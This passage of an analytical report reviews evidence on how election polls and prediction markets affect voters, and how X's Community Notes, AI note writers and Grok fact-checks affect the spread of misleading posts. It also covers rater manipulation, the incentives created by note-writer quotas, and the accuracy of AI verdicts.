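How certain voters were of the outcome explains much of the difference between the French and American results. Voters in the western territories knew who had won, whereas Gerber and colleagues' participants saw one poll during a campaign and could find others at any time. The participants also saw vote shares rather than win probabilities, which may matter because Westwood and colleagues' first experiment suggests that many of them would have thought a race with a clear leader was still fairly open.

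Gerber and colleagues also gave their polls to scattered individuals, so campaigns, journalists and most of the participants' neighbours never reacted to them. A published poll reaches all of these people. Close races attract more campaign spending, visits from party workers and news coverage, any of which could bring out voters who have never seen a poll. Gerber and colleagues combined both experiments to estimate that voters' beliefs about closeness explain at most 13% of the tendency for turnout to be higher in close elections. Published polls may still account for some of the rest by showing parties where to spend their money.

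Survey answers about voting are a poor substitute for turnout records. In the 2010 experiment, 84% of people who answered a later survey said they had voted, but official records showed 72% turnout among participants. About 93% of people in Westwood and colleagues' imaginary Senate race said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw, which left little room for an effect to appear. In Yang and colleagues' final survey, 77% said they had voted, compared with general turnout of 46%. People this committed to voting may be the least likely to change their plans because of a forecast.

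A poll that doesn't affect turnout may still affect which candidate people choose. Gerber and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which about 400 voters saw one of two polls. The poll showing a closer race didn't change whether they intended to vote, but it did change which candidate they preferred. The study was small and measured stated preferences, and the French evidence on choice has its own problems. Overall, there is good evidence that news of a settled result reduces turnout, and fairly good evidence that a single ordinary poll barely changes an individual's turnout. There is too little evidence to support a reliable figure for the bandwagon effect, such as the 0.3 points in the earlier election example.

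### Prediction markets and AI forecasts

Voters can now also read election forecasts as betting odds. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay out if a particular party or candidate wins. A contract that costs 60 cents and pays $1 implies roughly a 60% chance of that result. *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that this betting surged before the 2026 midterms, though it remained a small part of the markets' total trading. The markets had become prominent in 2024, when their odds pointed to Donald Trump's victory more clearly than traditional polls did.

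Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, describes a survey supported by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The survey found that market odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable, but this doesn't show that the odds change votes. The finding matters most where people vote strategically, such as in a party primary, where someone may abandon a favourite candidate who seems unlikely to win the general election. Some readers may also mistake a 60% chance of winning for a 20-point lead, because market odds are win probabilities rather than vote shares.

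Market prices may also follow published forecasts. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast mistakenly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives to 60%. Westwood and colleagues note that Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. However, the forecast error came from a misinterpretation of partial vote counts, and traders may have made the same mistake independently.

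If odds influence voters, a candidate's supporters have a reason to buy contracts just to make the candidate look stronger. Other traders could profit by betting against them, but the odds might mislead voters in the meantime. National Journal's *The risky bet of prediction markets* (2026) reports that election administrators feared the markets would complicate an already volatile election season. Lang and Price add that some policymakers and advocacy groups worry about insider trading and public faith in elections. These concerns don't show that the markets have changed any votes.

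The experiments on polls and statistical forecasts apply to AI forecasts only by analogy. An AI forecast that gives a candidate an 87% chance of winning could leave the same impression of a landslide. It may also repeat the market's forecast, as GPT-4.5's forecasts largely did when it was given market prices, and a voter who checks both might then take them for two independent forecasts. In simulated polls, a language model answers survey questions in place of real people. A reader who mistakes one for an ordinary poll may think it shows what other voters have said, when it shows only what the model predicts they would say.

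### Bans on publishing polls

Many countries restrict what the media can publish while people are voting. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries, of which 59 allowed exit polls on election day. In 41 of these, the law banned publishing the results until voting had ended. Germany can fine offenders up to €50,000, while the United States has no such ban. After the 2009 referendum, Denmark's Social Democrats proposed a ban, partly because of the doubtful claim that the exit poll had changed the result.

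France bans publishing exit polls until voting ends on the mainland, and ordinary opinion polls on election day and the day before. Until 2002, the ban on opinion polls lasted a week. The exit poll ban worked well when a few French broadcasters controlled the news, but polling companies have estimates by about 5 p.m., and foreign websites can now publish them. In 2007, so many French people looked for the figures that several Belgian and Swiss newspaper sites crashed. The ban now mostly leads curious voters to get the news from foreign media.

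Changing when people vote has worked better. Once France's western territories began voting on the Saturday, before the mainland, no mainland result could leak to them. Canada reduces the same problem by closing its polls at the same time across the country, so that no region votes after another region's result is known. Neither measure stops someone from leaking exit polls taken earlier the same day.

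The case for banning ordinary polls before an election is weaker. Gerber and colleagues' results suggest that these polls have little direct effect on turnout, and strategic voters need them to judge which candidates can win. Parties can still commission private polls during a ban, so voters may know less than the campaigns trying to persuade them. A ban written for newspapers and broadcasters might not cover the price of a betting contract or an AI assistant's reply to one voter, though either could reveal much the same information as a poll.

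## Fact-check labels and the spread of labelled posts

A fact-check label adds a verdict to a post that people can already see. The label rarely affects whether the claim is true, so the main question is how it affects the claim's spread. Most of the evidence from real platforms concerns Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate corrections shown under posts. This is because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that ranks the notes.

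### How X decides which notes to show

New members of the programme start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once they have a good enough record. At first, only members can see a new note, which they rate as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", but a group with shared politics could get a note approved that way. X now requires agreement among raters who usually disagree.

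Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, set out the model behind this rule. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, both on one scale from negative to positive. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note lean the same way, and lowers it if they lean opposite ways. iₙ is the note's helpfulness beyond what lenient raters and shared viewpoints can explain. In the 2022 version, a note with at least five ratings appeared publicly if its iₙ was 0.40 or more. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025)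 adds that the note's viewpoint must now lie within 0.5 of zero.

Nobody tells the algorithm what anyone's politics are. It infers every term from the pattern of ratings, by choosing the values that make the following sum as small as possible across all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²).

The last two parts are penalties for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where it can. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (so iᵤ is zero), and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. With those values held fixed, the model scores three notes as follows:

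| Ratings | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the +1 side rates the note, and everyone says "helpful" | 0.13 | 0.65 | No |
| Both sides rate it equally often, but only the +1 side says "helpful" | 0.26 | 0.49 | No |
| Both sides rate it equally often, and everyone says "helpful" | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |

The note in the top row has unanimous support and would have passed the old 84% test. In a survey of Twitter users, the notes this model selected scored better than those chosen by simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

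After a first run, the algorithm drops raters whose ratings matched the notes' provisional status less than 66% of the time, then recalculates everything. Raters could pass this check by waiting for a note's status and copying it, so Wojcik and colleagues counted only ratings made before the status was public.

The model measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note on a divisive subject can fail if one side rejects it.

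### Effects on the labelled post

The cleanest test of what a note does is an experiment in which Twitter randomly chose which users would see notes during normal use of the site. Wojcik and colleagues report that users who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it.

Later studies measured the spread of whole posts and found larger effects. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts on which someone had proposed a note. They matched posts whose notes became public with similar posts whose notes never did, then compared how reposting changed in each group around the time the note appeared. Over the next twelve hours, notes reduced reposts by 62% on average. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), who also compared noted posts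 with similar ones, estimated a fall of 46%.

These figures may be larger than Twitter's partly because preventing one repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it. If each viewer is 30% less likely to repost, direct reposts fall by 30%, reposts of those reposts by 51%, and the next generation by 66%. This would fit what Chuai and colleagues found in 2024: the effect grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. But the notes they studied didn't appear at random. Raters may reach agreement just as a news report or an official denial discredits the claim, and that news would also slow sharing. Twitter's experiment doesn't have this weakness, so its smaller estimate is the safer guide to how an individual reader reacts.

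Authors also deleted 17.3% of the posts with public notes, compared with 9.8% of the others, which makes deletion about three quarters more common among posts with public notes. Chuai and colleagues put the increase in the odds of deletion at 103%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that deletion became twice as common. Some of the difference may be because the posts with public notes were more plainly wrong.

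### Notes that arrive late

An earlier study of the whole platform, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), found no such benefit. After notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, misleading tweets with approved notes received 35.5% fewer retweets, relative to tweets whose notes had not won approval. But the same test showed a 39.5% drop for tweets that contributors had judged *not* misleading, which carried no public note, so something else had evidently changed on the platform at the same time.

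The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 2024 study counted reposts after the note appeared, whereas the 2023 study counted all the retweets a tweet ever received, most of which come early. In the 2024 data, an average post with a public note got half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews other estimates of the delay. One study of more than 2.2 million posts found an average of about 24 hours. Another found 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

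Suppose a misleading post would get a total of 10,000 reposts, and a note appears after 8,000 of them. If the note cuts later reposting by 62%, it prevents 1,240 of the remaining 2,000, or about 12% of the total. A 46% cut prevents 920, or about 9%. Even a note that stopped all later reposting would prevent only 20% of the total. If the note appeared after 5,000 reposts instead, a 62% cut would prevent 3,100.

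A reduction of that size would have been very hard to detect in the 2023 study. The study directly compared misleading tweets that had public notes with tweets judged not misleading, and estimated 17% fewer retweets, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% fewer to 17% more. That range easily includes a 12% reduction, but also no reduction at all. The average delay at the time was also more than two days, so the real reduction was probably smaller than in the example. The study's results are therefore compatible with notes slowing sharing once they appear, but they give a reason to doubt that notes did much about misinformation on Twitter as a whole.

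Early notes seem to help more, both because more of a post's spread is still to come and because they reduce that spread by a larger share. In the 2024 study, notes that appeared four to eight hours after a post cut later reposting by 68%, compared with 46% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. AI note writers can shorten drafting time, but a note still can't appear until enough people from both sides have rated it.

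### Posts without a note

Most misleading posts never get a public note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined X posts that made false claims about the American midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of them carried a note. NewsGuard put the failure rate at 93.1%, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes as a share of the posts sampled. With 13 noted posts, that rate would mean a sample of roughly 190. NewsGuard looked only at false election claims, so its figure doesn't describe misleading posts in general, and raters find it hardest to agree on subjects like elections.

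Truong and colleagues cite research showing that only 8.3% of the notes written by January 2025 became public, and that about 14% of posts with at least one proposed note received a public one. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study that found only 9% of such posts did. If 14% of posts with a proposed note receive a public one, each public note prevents 12% of its post's reposts, and all the posts are equally popular, then notes prevent less than 2% of these posts' total reposts.

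Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and now relies on its own version of Community Notes there. Like X, Meta requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree before it publishes a note. Only about 6% of the notes proposed in the programme's early months were published. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company can also copy an approved note to identical or nearly identical posts if contributors agree.

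The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under this system. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the notes did reach politicians' posts, but that amateurs use them differently from professional fact-checkers and sometimes for purposes other than checking facts. The number of notes therefore overstates the number of claims checked. Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in September 2026, although its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had called them an inadequate replacement for fact-checking.

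Labels may also affect posts that don't have them, because people who know that someone is labelling falsehoods may take the lack of a label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect and tested it in two experiments with more than 6,800 participants. In one experiment, people who saw no labels said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines said they would consider sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one.

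At those rates, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them. Below that, the extra sharing of unlabelled false headlines would outweigh the drop in sharing of labelled ones. Warnings covered only about 7% of NewsGuard's sample.

The implied truth effect should shrink when labels are rare. Suppose a reader thinks that half of the posts on a subject are false and that fact-checkers label 40% of the false ones. A post without a label then has a 37.5% chance of being false, so the missing label is fairly good evidence that the post is true. If fact-checkers label only 7% of the false posts, the chance is 48%, and the missing label is almost no evidence. Low coverage should therefore cause little harm through this effect unless readers believe that fact-checkers label a much larger share of false posts than they do.

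The effect has also been hard to reproduce. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that tags reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" made people less inclined to believe the tagged headlines but didn't change their belief in untagged ones. A general warning about misleading articles, however, made people doubt true headlines as well. Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because readers could then see that a headline without any mark had not been checked. X's notes appear only on posts that contributors consider misleading or short of context, so readers aren't reminded that other posts may be unchecked. Neither experiment used Community Notes or a live social media feed, though, and it is still unclear whether notes on X make unlabelled posts more believable.

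### The corrected authors

A public correction might make its target more careful. Mohammadi and colleagues' review cites a study from the system's pilot phase in which users who had received notes posted less often afterwards and wrote more reliable posts. Being corrected is also unpleasant. According to research in the same review, replies to a post contain 13% more anger and 16% more moral outrage once a note appears.

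A much larger study, first released in August 2026, found no such improvement. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. It compared corrected users with users who had written similar posts but whose proposed notes never became public. After a first correction, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading did not change significantly either.

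Some accounts differed from the average. The quarter that had posted the most misleading material before being corrected published 10.2% more posts afterward. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but the evidence for that figure is only suggestive. These users may have been defending themselves, or they may have posted more because the argument under the noted post brought them an audience. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

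The study counted only original posts, leaving out replies and reposts. Chuai and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment on X in which people who had shared false political news received a direct correction. These users' original posts didn't change, but what they reposted became more partisan, more toxic and less reliable. A similar change after a Community Note would not appear in the 2026 results. The safest reading is that a note limits the damage from one post without changing how its author behaves.

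### Biased and organised raters

Since a note needs support from both sides, a group can protect a post by stopping a correcting note from reaching agreement, without getting its own note approved. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a correcting note that became public about three hours after someone proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, it lost its approved status and disappeared from public view. Ordinary ratings could have had the same result, but the journalists found at least twenty other notes that the author's channel or another one had asked subscribers to rate.

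Truong and colleagues tested how much such behaviour the algorithm can withstand. They ran X's published code on artificial ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set in advance. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every realistic condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were.

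The simulation then included raters who marked down any note that seemed good enough to publish. When there were only a few, the algorithm removed them because they disagreed with everyone else. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and did this consistently, the check failed, because it compares raters with the consensus and they had shifted the consensus itself. No helpful note was published after that point. Groups making up between 5% and 20% of raters could suppress notes with a particular leaning by targeting only those notes.

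These percentages depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people rate notes, and nobody knows what share of X's real raters act in bad faith. A share of all raters may also be the wrong measure of what an attack requires. An ordinary note gets few ratings, so a few dozen people who all rate the same note could matter more than thousands scattered across the site.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million Community Notes ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters had supplied about 80% of them. The most active tenth were the most partisan, judging by whose posts they wanted corrected, and they repeatedly rated notes on posts by the same people.

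To measure how much the results depend on these people, Nudo and colleagues deleted their ratings and reran X's algorithm. Without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 public notes (3%) would no longer have qualified. Those notes failed because they lost support, so the ten raters had helped to get them published. That is a lot of influence for ten people, but it isn't evidence that they abused it. Limiting how many ratings one person could give would reduce the power of X's most partisan raters, but at first X would probably also publish fewer notes, and publish them later.

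## AI systems as public fact-checkers

AI systems now fact-check posts on X in two ways. AI note writers draft Community Notes, which appear under a post only if human raters approve them. Grok, X's AI assistant, replies in public when a user tags it under a post and asks "is this true?" The reply usually appears within about a minute, and nobody has to approve it.

### From draft to published note

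X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass a test before raters see its notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes for X's parent company, so they are assessing their own system.

The test covers a writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings also scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of previously approved notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. None of these checks tests whether a note is true.

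Once admitted, a writer has a daily limit that depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its recent notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total number of its recent notes. The main calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

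New AI writers may submit ten notes a day. If raters reject at least eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, its limit falls to two a day. Human writers have no such quota. Raters approve 10.4% of human writers' notes and reject 9.0%, for a hit rate (approvals minus rejections) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit only about five notes a day.

X supplies AI writers with lists of posts that users have questioned. The longest list had about 24,400 posts a day in June 2026, and a single public question to Grok could add a post to it. AI notes go through the same rating process as notes written by people, but are labeled for raters as AI-written. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be published. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that, so a shortage of raters limits how much AI writers can add.

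### Who writes the notes

AI writers' share of the Community Notes proposed on X rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Their share of published notes grew even faster. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes published in the first three weeks of May 2026.

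The largest writer belongs to X, although Indicator attributed this growth to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues report that X's Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 52% of the notes published from 2 to 29 June. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) likewise reported in October that X ran the six dominant AI writers. When other AI writers are included, 59% of the posts with a published note in June had one written by AI. Volunteers still decide which notes appear.

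The Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June, and its notes received 55% of the views of all published notes. It used only 22% of the ratings. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. In Purnell's data, however, which end in March, the median wait for a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

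People wrote every published note before the first AI writer arrived. By September 2026, X was publishing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier. If AI still wrote at least 52% of them, as it had in June, people were publishing about 11% fewer notes than before. In that case, most of the AI notes were additional, though some may have replaced notes that people would have written.

### Are AI notes better?

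Raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes in Purnell's data and 8.9% of the human ones. When raters reached a decision, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. But these differences partly reflect which posts each group chose. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, and their quotas penalize unsuccessful notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided some of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. They built their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters approved 13.1% of these, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were at a disadvantage, though, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so two thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds came first. The AI notes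 also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. In the full data, politically moderate raters rated AI notes about ten percentage points more favourably. This advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially on the right, and there was no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

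These results show that raters like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but not that AI notes are more accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. Experts did not check the AI notes in Miller and colleagues' evaluation or in Li and Bakker's.

DiResta, who has studied rumours over several American elections, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and found that it often couldn't access reliable evidence. State and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and officials may post explanations on social media that the AI writer can't retrieve. It can't use that information until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere.

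Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a note will be published. DiResta describes posts claiming that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI systems both wrote notes, but raters didn't agree on any of them, so none appeared.

### Writing what raters will approve

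The Community Writer learns from ratings at almost every stage. One model predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note. Two versions of Grok then draft notes, a standard one and one trained on what people previously found helpful. Several filters discard weak drafts, and one compares each draft with 100 recent approved notes and 100 that raters rejected or that the system deleted. Another model checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. New ratings can then help train later versions of the writer.

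This loop saves volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues found that 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that were eventually published, compared with 17% for the best human writers. But the loop rewards notes that raters approve of, whether or not they are true.

The quotas give every AI writer a reason to avoid divisive subjects. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, and raters approve 20 and reject none. Its hit rate is 20%, so it may submit 500 notes a day. It then submits 50 accurate notes on disputed election claims. Raters approve two of them and can't agree on the rest. The public sees two more useful corrections, but the writer's hit rate falls to 14.7% and its limit to 190 notes a day.

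The model that chooses posts could also make its own predictions come true. If it predicts that a post won't get an approved note, the Community Writer doesn't write one. Unless someone else writes a successful note, the prediction comes true, and the post is added to the training data as an example of one not worth trying. In June the model discarded 83% of the posts on the longest list, including about a quarter of the listed posts on which people got a note published, so some of its negative predictions were too pessimistic.

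Notes from other writers reveal such mistakes, and Miller and colleagues sensibly used only those notes to test the model. But this check will weaken if other writers produce fewer notes. Miller and colleagues don't report whether the loop has narrowed the range of subjects that notes cover.

Early deletion also gives a note's first few raters more power. If three or four people dislike a note, it may disappear before anyone else can rate it. The deletion model accounts for the raters' viewpoints, which should offer some protection against organised groups, but a group would need far fewer people to get a note deleted early than to outweigh dozens of later ratings.

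### Human feedback on AI drafts

Since February 2026, people have also been able to suggest changes to some AI notes. An experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note", and raters can propose edits, which Grok may use in a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes produced up to 5 May, which covered 10,600 posts.

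The final versions of the notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, though many notes got worse at some point. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. When Grok adopted one, the note's score rose by about 0.085 more than it otherwise would have, on a scale where notes originally needed 0.40 to be published. Suggestions from people with extreme political views were linked to smaller gains.

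Feedback probably improves notes, but how much is uncertain because the study has no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions. Grok also replaces unpopular drafts more readily, and when a draft scored badly partly by chance, its replacement would tend to score better even without suggestions.

Only 1.8% of the collaborative notes won approval and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The collaborative notes did extend coverage a little, since 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

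### Asking Grok

In *Fact-checking using AI* (2026), Thomas Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok or a bot run by the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports this count and adds a sample of 47,899 questions to Grok from January and February 2026. The median reply took 59 seconds.

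Most of Grok's replies have tiny audiences. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A few replies may have been widely seen, but a typical verdict reaches few people beyond the person who asked. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that Grok's posts drew about 37.5% fewer direct replies than human posts in the same conversations.

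Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and those with Community Notes. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a proposed note. Many of those prompts were jokes or general questions, but even among posts that people asked Grok to verify, only 10% had a proposed note and 2.2% a published one. Posts that attracted more Grok prompts were no more likely to get a published note. X has since begun using questions to Grok to choose posts for AI note writers, so the two systems may be more closely connected now.

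In Wack and Warren's newer sample, 3.3% of the questioned posts had a published Community Note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which X's rules don't allow Community Notes to do. It gave the verdict "true" to 51.4% of the posts it judged either true or false. A mistaken Grok verdict can therefore endorse a false post as well as discredit an accurate one.

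People may also ask Grok because they don't want to start an argument. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the human corrections and none of those involving Grok. The study was small and observational, and the Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true. Asking a question may provoke less hostility than telling someone they are wrong, even without an AI system involved.

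### How often Grok is right

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, found a larger gap on 100 posts, with 54.5% agreement for Grok's public replies and 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

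Even a perfect fact-checker couldn't agree with three people who disagree with each other, so the newer figures don't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time. They don't establish that Grok was as reliable as a professional either, because fact-checkers with similar rates of agreement can make different kinds of mistakes, such as confusing "mostly true" with "true" or accepting an invented event. The figures are also for Grok 3, which is now an old model.

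Breaking news is harder to fact-check because there may be little reliable evidence yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war in the Middle East, Grok sometimes correctly cited professional fact-checkers but sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images.

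Access to good evidence seems to matter a great deal to how well AI systems check facts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models struggled to match PolitiFact's ratings on its six-point scale, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence. Readers of Grok's replies often can't judge the evidence for themselves. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of replies named a source or gave a link.

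### Effects on belief and sharing

Early evidence suggested that AI fact-checks might do as much harm as good. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) described an experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, which a journal published in 2024. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. Some participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them.

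ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed that headline less. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, people believed the headline more, perhaps because they took the lack of a clear "false" as a sign that it might be true. A fact-checker that catches most falsehoods can still fail to help readers if its errors and unsure verdicts mislead them.

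Newer results are more encouraging. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's verdicts when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's. An AI verdict's influence therefore depends partly on the reputation of the system that issued it. This experiment and the earlier one used different models and posts, so better AI may not be the only reason for the better result.

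In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann tested engagement rather than belief. In a simulated social media feed, 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Hegemann expected AI notes to reduce engagement with the misleading posts less than professional fact-checks or Community Notes. According to LSE USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics, AI fact-checks may instead have reduced it the most.

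In these experiments, researchers showed participants the verdicts. On X, someone usually has to ask Grok for one, and most people who see the post never see the answer. It is also unclear how much harm wrong verdicts do on the live site. Raters approved a note calling the post misleading on 1.6% of the posts that Grok had judged true, but over a third of those notes disputed the framing or a minor detail rather than the main claim. Almost 90% of the posts Grok judged true had no proposed note to check the verdict against.

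### Effects on the spread of posts

No published study appears to have measured how AI-written notes or Grok's public replies affect the spread of the posts they judge. Miller and colleagues counted views of notes but not reposts of the posts they were attached to. De and colleagues left effects on engagement to future research. Bobek and colleagues studied the audience for Grok's replies but not what readers did after seeing them.

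X places approved AI-written notes under posts in the same way as human ones, so they probably reduce sharing once they appear, as existing research on Community Notes found for human notes. The size of the effect could differ, because AI writers choose different posts and some readers may distrust a note if they learn that AI wrote it.

The analogy is much weaker for Grok. A published note appears to everyone who sees the post, but a reply with 44 views can hardly slow a post that thousands of people are sharing. Grok could matter more when a reply becomes prominent or someone shares a screenshot of it. A "true" verdict might even make a post spread faster.

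Grok may also affect spread indirectly, by reducing the number of notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used activity in the three months before Grok's launch on X to project what would have happened without it. Note requests, proposed notes and ratings fell below the projected trend over the next three months. If people were asking Grok instead of writing notes, some posts may have received a reply that few people saw instead of a note visible to everyone. But a projection can't separate the effect of Grok's launch from the effects of other changes at the time. AI writers have since raised the number of published notes well above its earlier level.

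## Measuring how much a verdict changed the outcome

A verdict's influence is the difference between what happened after it was announced and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both, because the same post can't spread both with and without a fact-check, and the same firm can't borrow both with and without a downgrade. A record of accuracy doesn't measure this influence either, because a verdict that caused its own confirmation also counts as accurate.

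Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain cancer, and the patients fall into two groups of equal size. With treatment, 80% of group A and 60% of group B survive. Without it, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would. The treatment has harsh side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a good outlook. A model trained on past records correctly predicts lower survival for group B, the hospital stops treating that group, and the group's survival rate falls to 30%.

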